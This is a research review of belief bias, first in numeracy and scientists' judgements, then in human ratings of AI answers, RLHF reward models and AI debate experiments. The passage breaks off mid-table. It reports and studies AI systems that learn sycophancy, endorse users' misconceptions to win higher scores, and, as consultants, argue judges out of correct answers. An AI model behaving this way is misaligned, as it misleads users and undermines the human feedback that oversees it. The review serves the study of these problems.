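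The wider record also counts against the original finding. Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent team that reproduced it, using Australian participants. They also list six studies that did not reproduce it and three with mixed results. One of the mixed studies, by Persson and colleagues in 2021, had 3,000 participants. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, report that this study found no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias.

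In Sweden, the effect of numeracy seems to depend on the topic. Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow*, gave 1,207 Swedes tables about refugees and crime, and about gender quotas and company performance. More numerate people were less biased about refugees but more biased about quotas. An earlier Swedish experiment had also found that numeracy reduced bias about refugees. The 2021 study used only one version of each table, with crime falling in the refugee table and companies with quotas doing worse in the other, so the researchers could not check whether the bias reversed when the data did.

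Yu and Opfer's result was closer to the original when they looked at prior beliefs instead of politics. They recruited 1,000 Americans through the paid-task website Mechanical Turk. Numeracy did not significantly increase the effect of participants' politics, but it helped them more when the correct answer matched what they already believed about the skin cream or the gun ban. Because the effect appeared for both topics, and few people's identity depends on a skin cream, it fits the idea that numerate people rely more on their expectations.

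This analysis was unplanned. More numerate participants did better when the correct answer was that a rash or crime had increased, but worse when it had decreased, which neither theory predicts. They may have leaned towards one answer for some other reason, so the result needs repeating with a different sample.

#### What comparing able and less able people leaves out

Researchers cannot randomly assign people a level of numeracy. Numerate people have usually had more education, and they may follow politics more closely or take more care over surveys. Stagnaro and colleagues' result changed little when they adjusted for the demographic data they had collected, but those data would not cover everything associated with numeracy.

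Numeracy could affect bias even when a study finds equal bias at every level of numeracy. Suppose that numeracy makes people less biased, but numerate people also care more about politics, which makes them more biased. The two effects could cancel out. The replications therefore give good reason to doubt that numerate people are more biased than others about these tables, but they are much weaker evidence about how a statistics course would affect someone's bias.

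Experimenters can get around part of the problem by changing how much people can think. Strömbäck and colleagues randomly gave half their participants 45 seconds to answer each question and the rest as long as they liked. Hurrying people should reduce bias if it depends on clever reasoning, and increase it if it comes from a failure to think. Time pressure made no difference to bias. The pressure was fairly mild, though, because participants could read the background to each problem before the clock started, and those without a limit typically took only 56 seconds.

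Another approach is to make the problem easier, so that it requires less ability. Yu and Opfer showed some people the same data as shaded lines of equal length, so that they could compare the proportions by eye. On the first problem, 56% of these people answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw a table. The lines helped about as much with skin cream as with gun control, so they improved accuracy without specifically reducing political bias. But *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023), a short conference abstract, reports that people's bias fell significantly when they saw a simplified version of a political problem. This fits Hutmacher and colleagues' view that bias is strongest when information is ambiguous.

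### Intelligence and favouring one's own side

General intelligence might reduce bias more than a specific skill such as interpreting tables. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested this in *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007). Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate claims from one's own point of view. In two experiments, they asked a total of 1,484 university students to rate contentious claims about factual questions, such as whether second-hand smoke is harmful. They then compared students whose personal circumstances differed, such as smokers and non-smokers.

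The groups rated the claims differently, as expected. But students with higher cognitive ability showed only slightly less of this bias than other students. Thinking styles such as open-mindedness also made little difference.

The students were not told to set their own views aside, so the experiments do not show whether able people could do better if they tried. University students also differ less in ability than the general public, which makes any effect of ability harder to detect.

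*Lazy, Not Biased* (2019), by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, seems to suggest the opposite. In two studies, 3,446 people judged the accuracy of true and false news headlines, some favouring Democrats and others Republicans. They also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each problem has an obvious but wrong answer. People who score well on it tend to question their first thought.

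People who scored high on the Cognitive Reflection Test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own politics. If people used their reasoning mainly to defend their side, high scorers should have been especially willing to believe false headlines that favoured it. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people believe false news mostly because they do not think enough about it.

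These two findings are compatible because Stanovich and West measured how much people favour their own side, whereas Pennycook and Rand's main result is about how well people tell true from false. The made-up figures below show how someone can get better at telling true from false while favouring their own side as much as before.

| Headlines the reader believes | Less reflective reader | More reflective reader |
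|---|---|---|
| Congenial and true | 65% | 75% |
| Congenial and false | 45% | 30% |
| Uncongenial and true | 55% | 65% |
| Uncongenial and false | 35% | 20% |

The less reflective reader believes 20 percentage points more of the true headlines than of the false ones, and the more reflective reader believes 45 points more. Both believe 10 points more of the congenial headlines than of the uncongenial ones. A researcher who measured only accuracy would conclude that reflection helps, while one who measured only the preference for congenial headlines would conclude that it has no effect.

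In the American replication of the table experiment, numerate people were also more accurate overall but no less influenced by their politics. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* partly fits this pattern. More numerate participants were better at distinguishing the outcomes of two invented studies, but the researchers could not establish whether numeracy changed how much people's attitudes biased their judgements.

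Some evidence does not fit this account. Kahan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kahan in which people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to accept or reject evidence according to whether it suited their politics. Able people can also be more divided in their opinions outside the laboratory. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger* describes research that followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020 and tested their numeracy and vocabulary. The political divide over the virus was wider among people with higher scores.

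However, opinions about a pandemic depend on what people have read and heard as well as how they evaluate it. People with large vocabularies may follow the news more and so learn sooner what their party thinks. Their opinions could then divide more along party lines even if able and less able people judged each piece of evidence the same way.

### Working knowledge

Knowledge of a topic is distinct from general reasoning ability, so an expert on gun control may be poor at arithmetic. Working knowledge is the information about a topic that people can bring to mind when they need it. Researchers typically measure it by asking people to write down what they know, which gives a better idea of what they could use against an argument than a general intelligence test does.

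Michael Biek, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1996, cited by Tormala and Rucker) found that people with more working knowledge were either more biased or more objective, depending on how strongly they felt.

The same knowledge could either reduce bias or increase it. Suppose a nurse who knows a lot about vaccine trials reads that a new vaccine is safe because none of the 200 people in a trial had a serious reaction. She knows that such a small trial would probably not reveal a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. If she has no strong feelings about the vaccine, this knowledge helps her see that the argument is weak. If she strongly supports vaccination, she may not think of it, but she would if an opponent of vaccination cited a trial that small. A reader who knows nothing about trials would miss the flaw in both cases.

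Taber and Lodge's politically informed students were more biased, while numerate people in the American replication were not. This may be because political knowledge, unlike numeracy, supplies ready-made objections. But the two studies also used different tasks, which may explain the different results instead.

The role of feeling is uncertain too, because people who feel strongly may have learned mainly the facts that support their own side. In that case, their one-sided knowledge would cause the bias, and their strong feelings would only be a sign of it.

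### Scientists judging research

Scientists have both ability and knowledge, and they are trained to judge methods separately from results. The psychologist Michael Mahoney tested how well they do this in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). He asked 75 journal reviewers to assess a manuscript. Every version described the same experimental procedure, but the results either supported the view that the reviewers were likely to hold, contradicted it, were mixed, or were left out.

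Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results contradicted their own theoretical view. Different reviewers of the same manuscript also agreed poorly. Training and experience had not removed the bias, even though reviewing was part of their normal work.

Jonathan Koehler found a similar result in his 1993 experiments, reported in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*. The participants were advanced science students in the first experiment and working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy, in the second. Both groups rated research reports as better research when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

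The effect was also larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had assigned people to groups properly. A specific question has a narrower range of defensible answers, so a belief has less influence on the rating. This suggests that journals might get fairer reviews by asking about particular features of a study before asking for an overall verdict, although Koehler did not test that.

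Koehler argued that the scientists' ratings might be defensible on Bayesian grounds. This defence is stronger for scientists than for most people, since scientists often have good evidence for their beliefs. It is weaker when a field is divided, because the two sides cannot both have good grounds for confidence.

Neither Koehler nor Mahoney compared scientists with untrained people judging the same reports. Their experiments therefore show that expertise does not eliminate the bias, but they do not show whether expertise reduces it. Even such a comparison would not isolate the effect of training, because scientists also have careers and reputations that depend on particular theories. These might increase their bias while their training reduced it.

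Researchers' views may also affect the findings they produce. In *Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026), the economist George Borjas and the sociologist Nate Breznau analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, used the same data to estimate whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes. The researchers had stated their views on immigration policy before starting.

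Teams that favoured immigration tended to estimate that it had a more positive effect on support for welfare than teams that opposed it. The difference came from the statistical models they chose. Analysts make many such choices, including which countries and years to include, and often several options are reasonable. An analyst may reconsider these choices after getting an unexpected estimate but keep them after getting an expected one.

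This would be the same behaviour that Kahan's team proposed for the skin cream table, but the analysis did not record what the researchers were thinking. Their views on immigration were also not assigned to them. Some may have favoured immigration because earlier research persuaded them that its effects were good, and that research may also have influenced their choice of model. Reviewers with different views might question those choices, but Mahoney's results suggest that they would be quicker to question choices that led to an answer they disliked.

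## Whether human ratings of AI answers and explanations favour what raters expect

The journal reviewers in Mahoney's experiment were harsher on manuscripts whose results contradicted their views. People who rate AI answers do a similar job. If they favour answers that match their expectations, an AI system trained on their choices may learn to give those answers whether or not they are correct.

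Raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, but the tendency is weak and often sensible, since users are often right. Researchers rarely record raters' own beliefs, so they know much less about whether raters favour answers that match them. Studies of AI explanations suggest that people's beliefs affect how they use an explanation, but these studies mostly measured people's predictions or decisions rather than their ratings of the reasoning.

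### How raters' choices train an AI system

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, then trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the usual way of turning choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

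P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2.5 points higher has a 92% chance. Training infers the scores from raters' choices, so if raters choose A over B 73% of the time, the reward model learns to score A about 1 point higher.

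Raters' choices do not record their reasons, so anything that sways raters can affect the scores. Although nobody had asked raters to reward length or confidence, research cited in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that reward models trained on human judgements favoured longer answers, and that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

### Agreeing with the user and agreeing with the rater

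Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks how to use the rest. One answer accepts the claim and suggests exercises, and the other explains that the claim is false. A rater might choose the first answer because they also believe the claim, or because they know it is false but want to be supportive, and the developer receives the same label in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues call the second possibility self-agreement, which is the prior belief effect applied to AI answers. The table shows when the correct answer agrees with the user, the rater, both or neither.

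| | Rater knows the truth | Rater holds the misconception |
|---|---|---|
| **User is right** | Correct answer agrees with both | Correct answer agrees only with the user |
| **User is wrong** | Correct answer agrees only with the rater | Correct answer agrees with neither |

To separate these influences, researchers need to know what the user and the rater each believe. They can often work out the user's belief from the prompt. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that the available datasets typically contain only prompts, answers and choices, sometimes with the time of each choice or a number identifying the rater. Most of the research is therefore about agreement with the user.

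A choice between whole answers is also weak evidence of how the rater judged the reasoning in them. An answer can reach a correct conclusion through bad reasoning, and a rater who chooses it may have judged the reasoning, the conclusion or both.

### Early evidence that raters reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for signs that raters encourage sycophancy, where an AI system seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, including how truthful the answers were and how well they matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices when the others were equal.

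Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

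This is a correlation, and the features are GPT-4's judgements. Answers that match a user's views may also be better in ways the 23 features miss. If the user is right, for example, an answer that agrees with them is also right on that point.

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases where the user is wrong. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared two answers to each, one that agreed with it and one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive, because the researchers had generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five paid online workers chose between each pair of answers, without access to the internet.

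The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 also usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the agreeing answer scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions, so the quality of the explanation seems to matter a great deal.

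These workers had not written the prompts, so they had no mistake of their own to defend, but some may have shared the user's misconception. Sharma and colleagues ranked difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated each misconception to be true, and many people may also believe the misconceptions it rated as likely. The workers may have done worse on hard items because they already believed the false answer, or because they had no opinion and found it convincing. We cannot tell which without a record of their beliefs.

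### Three datasets and the users who were right

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualification. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, an October 2026 analysis from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge whether each claim a user made was valid. They also used it to place each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly endorsing what the user said.

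They applied this to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the public on an open website, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. The margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected answer did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

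| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Chosen answer agreed less | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters in all three datasets leaned towards agreement, though only barely in Community Alignment. The next table gives the margins for some kinds of claim.

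| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters often favoured agreement most strongly where it was appropriate, which counts against the idea that they simply like answers that flatter the user. Chatbot Arena was a clear exception, as voters there favoured agreement most strongly when the user's claim about morals or relationships was invalid.

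Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted answers that agreed with a user's claim when they should have corrected or qualified it. Chosen answers did this slightly more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Chosen answers were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points in the same datasets. Raters' preference for agreement is therefore partly a sensible dislike of answers that dispute valid claims.

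However, these small differences are less reassuring than they look, because in most pairs both answers agreed inappropriately or neither did, so the rater's choice could not make a difference. Among pairs in which exactly one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. A rater who reliably noticed the fault and cared about it would choose that answer much less than half the time. The results are good evidence that raters do not strongly prefer flattery, but they also suggest that raters do little to discourage it.

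Grading errors by the language model would push these percentages towards 50%. Its grades matched those of human experts in more than 90% of test cases, but matched those of two other language models only moderately on the real data. It classified 42% of answers as inappropriately agreeable, compared with 31% and 32% for the others. The margins were positive in every dataset with all three models, so their direction is more certain than their size.

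The analysis did not include the raters' own beliefs. A rater who chose an answer endorsing an invalid claim may have been humouring the user or may have thought the claim was true. The small margins weaken the idea that raters generally reward agreement with the user, but raters could produce such margins and still strongly favour answers that match their own beliefs.

### How training can enlarge a small preference

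A system trained to get high scores can exploit even a slight preference among raters. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this makes a system more sycophantic. They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and compared each answer that endorses the belief with each answer that corrects it. If a proportion p of raters would choose the endorsing answer, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is positive when p is above 50% and negative below. Their bias statistic is the average of these log-odds across all such pairs, weighted by how likely the system is to produce the answers in each pair.

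If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices correctly, a positive bias statistic means that endorsing answers will get higher scores on average. Endorsing answers can score lower on average even if raters usually choose them. Suppose an endorsing answer competes with ten equally likely corrections. Raters choose it 55% of the time against nine of them, but only 10% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. Its log-odds are 0.20 against each of the nine and −2.20 against the tenth, which average −0.04, so the corrections would score slightly higher on average.

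When answers that endorse a false belief score higher on average than answers that don't, a small amount of training makes the system endorse the belief more often. With heavier training, the result depends more on the few highest-scoring answers of each kind than on the averages. A system that almost never endorses the belief before training will hardly change, because it produces too few endorsing answers for training to favour.

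Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then had a system write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more answers, the result became more sycophantic on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The experiment supports the theory about scores and training, but it does not show why the original raters made their choices.

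Much of the sycophancy in finished systems may also come from other stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. After learning from example answers, but before any training on preferences, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the final versions. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

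This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which preferences can push a system in either direction. But it means we cannot infer from a system's sycophancy that its raters were biased. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a further cause of sycophancy, unrelated to raters. When they put a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

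### When most raters share a misconception

An invented example shows how raters' beliefs could affect training even if the raters aren't trying to please anyone. Suppose two rationales give opposite answers to a question, and only one is correct. The correct rationale is also better argued, which adds 1 point to its score on the Bradley–Terry scale, so raters with no opinion would choose it 73% of the time. Agreeing with a rater's belief adds 1.5 points to a rationale's score.

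Raters who know the truth give the correct rationale an advantage of 2.5 points (1 + 1.5) and choose it 92% of the time. Raters with the misconception give it a disadvantage of 0.5 points (1 − 1.5) and choose it 38% of the time. They still respond to its quality, since they would choose it only 18% of the time if the two rationales were equally well argued.

If 80% of raters hold the misconception, the proportion of correct labels is 0.2 × 92% + 0.8 × 38% = 49%. The table shows the results for other pools of raters. The last column is the advantage the reward model would learn for the correct rationale, which is always 1 point better in quality.

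| Raters with the misconception | Labels that favour the correct rationale | Learned advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | +2.50 |
| 20% | 81% | +1.48 |
| 50% | 65% | +0.62 |
| 80% | 49% | −0.05 |
| 100% | 38% | −0.50 |

Hiring more raters from the same pool does not help. At 80%, a single rater chooses the correct rationale 49% of the time. A majority of 101 raters would choose it about 40% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 20% of the time, because a larger sample more reliably reflects the pool's slight preference for the wrong answer. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues define their bias statistic by the preferences of the whole pool. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences or giving raters assistance. In this example, assistance would help, but adding people would help only if they held different beliefs.

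Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk likewise argue that independent errors around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, but that a shift remains when something pushes many raters in the same direction. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift, but have not tested this. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Being inconsistent is different from holding a firm false belief, but the findings do show that it is unsafe to assume raters' errors will cancel out.

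On the Bayesian account, each rater in the example may be reasoning sensibly. But the developer wants to know how good the rationale is, which is closer to the likelihood ratio than to the rater's final opinion. When a thousand raters let the same belief affect their choices, the developer can easily mistake that shared belief for independent judgements of the rationale.

No measurement of AI answers supports the specific figure of 1.5 points. In Deans-Browne and Singmann's study, strong beliefs outweighed argument quality in people's ratings of political arguments, but those ratings used a different scale.

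#### Raters who write their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a system will become more sycophantic if raters judge answers to their own prompts. This should happen if raters commonly favour answers that agree with their own beliefs, because a rater who wrote the prompt always shares the user's belief, while an independent rater shares it only as often as other people do.

Chatbot Arena voters strongly preferred answers that agreed with invalid moral claims, as we would expect if they were defending their own views. But the three datasets also differ in their topics, their raters and the AI systems that wrote the answers. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims but seemed open to disagreement, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. A proper test would randomly assign raters to judge answers to their own prompts or to other people's.

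### Beliefs and explanations of AI answers

Research on explanations of AI systems has considered people's beliefs more directly. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) raises the concern that an explanation can seem to help people understand a system when they are relying on what they already believe.

In the first experiment, 123 online workers read a question and a passage and tried to predict which words an AI system would give as its answer. Some also saw an explanation that highlighted the ten words that had supposedly influenced the system most. One system usually answered correctly. The other followed an odd rule, choosing the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared.

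Without an explanation, workers predicted the odd system's answer only 16% of the time and predicted the correct answer instead 48% of the time, even though they saw the system's real answer after each attempt. They kept expecting it to answer as a person would. Highlights raised accurate predictions of its answer to 58% with one method and 69% with another. For the accurate system, the first method did better, with 84% against 79%. An evaluation that used only the accurate system, as most earlier ones had, would have favoured the first method, although it was worse at showing people something they did not expect.

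The workers were predicting answers, so the experiment did not test whether they rated explanations higher when those explanations matched their beliefs. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) did collect ratings. Its 136 participants judged answers to questions about a passage, and half of the answers were wrong. Most participants also saw an explanation, either in words or as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the passage said to matter most.

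Participants rated explanations of the AI's correct answers as more helpful and of higher quality than explanations of its wrong ones. But those who were more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the AI more did worse at the task. Participants scored highest with the saliency maps that got the lowest ratings, though the differences in scores between types of explanation were not statistically significant. The AI was wrong half the time, which favoured suspicious participants, so trust might be more useful with a more accurate system. Still, the results are a reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as a measure of how much it helps.

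Pafla and colleagues suggest that people may compare a saliency map with their own idea of which words are relevant, and approve of the map if the two match. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". This interpretation is plausible, but testing it would require asking people which words they consider relevant before showing them the map.

#### Employment counsellors and an unwelcome reason

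A field experiment shows that an explanation can make decisions worse when it conflicts with what people believe. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied 156 counsellors at six public job centres in a European Union country. An algorithm predicted whether newly unemployed people were at low, medium or high risk of being out of work for a year or more. Counsellors could keep the prediction or replace it with their own. Those at three randomly chosen centres also saw six features of the person's case that had contributed to the prediction.

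The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from how counsellors at the other three centres changed the predictions. These counsellors tended to lower the predicted risk for people with a college education, but the algorithm associated college education with higher risk. An explanation that listed college education as a reason for a high-risk prediction therefore conflicted with what counsellors seemed to believe.

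Wan and colleagues compared counsellors' final assessments with what later happened in 5,728 cases that the algorithm had rated high-risk. Assessments were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate when counsellors saw an explanation that did not mention college education than when they saw no explanation. When the explanation did mention it, accuracy was a further 10 points lower. Most of this further drop came from cases in which counsellors changed the algorithm's prediction, where the drop was more than 20 points. Counsellors who changed the prediction also became less confident in their assessments, while those who kept it became more confident.

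Wan and colleagues think the disputed feature distracted counsellors from other relevant information. Or it may have reminded them of a belief that happened to be less accurate than the algorithm during those months. In a different job market, the same belief might have improved their decisions.

Because the stakes were real and the counsellors were experienced, the experiment is more informative about professional judgement than a short online task. But the researchers assigned only six centres, so differences between centres could account for some of the effect. They also assumed that all the counsellors shared the belief about college education, and some may not have. The counsellors' decisions show that the explanation affected them, but not whether they thought it was a bad one.

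### What happens if researchers record raters' beliefs

A limited search found no study that recorded raters' beliefs before showing them an AI system's rationales and then compared their ratings of correct and incorrect ones, though such a study may exist. Experiments on AI debate are similar in that they record judges' beliefs, but they ask judges to decide which answer is right rather than to rate the reasoning.

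*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured people's beliefs before and after they read an AI answer. In 21% of cases, people switched to the AI's position, and in 29% they already agreed with it and became more certain. But these changes in belief don't show how highly people rated the answers, because people can move towards an argument they rate poorly, as they did in the capital punishment experiments.

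In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 participants to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and varied whether those figures were right. About a week earlier, participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and those who favoured automation accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. However, the survey measured attitudes to AI in general, and few participants would have had any belief about a particular company's emissions.

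A direct test could combine these methods. Raters would give their views on a set of questions and, a week later, rate rationales for both expected and unexpected answers. Some rationales would be sound and others would contain a known error. The set would also need flawed rationales for correct answers, since otherwise a rater could do well by judging the answer alone.

The results would help a developer decide what to do about the bias. In the invented example, belief adds or subtracts the same 1.5 points for every rater, and both groups respond equally to quality. The log-odds of choosing the correct rationale are 2.5 among raters who know the truth and −0.5 among the rest. These log-odds average 1, which is the correct rationale's advantage in quality. A developer who knew which raters held which belief could therefore correct for the bias by giving the two groups equal weight. But if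 raters were also worse at noticing errors in rationales they agreed with, reweighting their choices would not recover the errors they missed.

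## Judges with known beliefs deciding between AI arguments

Preference datasets don't record what raters believed beforehand, but two teams studying AI debate did. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with known views on COVID-19 to judge claims about the disease. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known developments in science and technology as their topic.

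In both experiments, people chose the right answer more often after reading AI arguments for both sides, including those who had started with mistaken views. But the experiments show very little about how people examined the arguments.

### Debate, consultancy and the first answer

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

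In a consultancy, a single AI system (the consultant) argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. This is closer than debate to ordinary RLHF, in which nobody disputes the AI's case. Researchers normally assign the consultant the correct answer about half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score about 50%. In a debate, one of the AI systems always argues for the correct answer.

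Judges answer the question once before reading any arguments and again afterwards. Suppose that 60 out of 100 judges are right after a debate. The same 60 may have been right beforehand, in which case the debate corrected no one. Or perhaps only 40 were right beforehand, and the debate corrected 25 judges and misled 5. We need the first set of answers to distinguish these cases and to count how often judges give up a correct belief.

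### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks.

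The judges then had three rounds of discussion with either one or two copies of GPT-4o and could ask questions in each round. The AI systems could cite reliable and unreliable web sources, which the judges could not check. Each format produced 448 sessions.

| Judges and format | Correct before | Correct after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
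| Sceptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. It raised sceptics' accuracy by 7.0 points, but consultancy also helped them. Their final accuracy was only 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Allowing for sceptics' starting accuracy reduces the difference to 2 points. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the 4.7 points as sceptics' improvement under debate.

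Mainstream judges did much worse under consultancy than under debate, mainly because they gave up correct answers more often. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics' changes of answer did not differ significantly between the two formats.

Consultancy also raised judges' confidence in wrong answers more than debate did. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident, out of 100, after a consultancy and 10 points more confident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well confidence matched accuracy. It averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and whether they were right, so lower scores are better, and someone who always answered "50% sure" would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266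 to 0.335.

However, all 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice, which could account for some of debate's advantage. This difference would not explain why both belief groups improved during the debates, although careful people might have improved under any format.

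#### How readily judges changed their answers

Judges gave up their first answer about 60% of the time in the 223 consultancies where a lone consultant disputed it. If people work hard to refute arguments that conflict with their beliefs, the consultants should have had more trouble changing judges' answers. Judges switched about 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% when the consultant was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Sceptics did this better than mainstream judges. Wrong consultants talked sceptics out of a correct answer 39% of the time and mainstream judges 61% of the time, while right consultants corrected the two groups about equally often.

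This is far from stubborn resistance, but many judges may have had few prior beliefs about the claims to defend. Before reading anything, mainstream judges were right only about 2 percentage points more often than sceptics in the debates and 4 points in the consultancies. Judges' general views on COVID-19 evidently did not determine their answers on many of the specific claims. Someone can distrust vaccines without having an opinion on whether men produce more antibodies than women.

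Confidence in the first answer mattered more. Among debate judges who started with a wrong answer, 62% of those with low confidence switched to the right one, compared with 50% with moderate confidence and 33% with high confidence. Biased elaboration would produce this pattern, but so would Bayesian reasoning, since a confident person needs stronger evidence to change their mind.

### Correct and mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

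Carro and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken beliefs. They wrote a true and a false general statement about each of ten developments, including supersonic aircraft and computers capable of a billion billion calculations a second. Each participant chose the statement they believed. If one group was too large, the researchers randomly removed some of its members.

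Participants then chose between two more specific statements, each of which fitted a different general belief. For example, someone who thinks that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States restricted an existing market for supersonic flights in the 1970s. They may prefer the false alternative, that the government funded research and then decided such flights were not viable.

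In all, 507 people took part in five experiments. The main result comes from 92 people who each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

| Format and general belief | Correct before | Correct after | Switched to correct | Switched to incorrect |
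|---|---|---|---|---|
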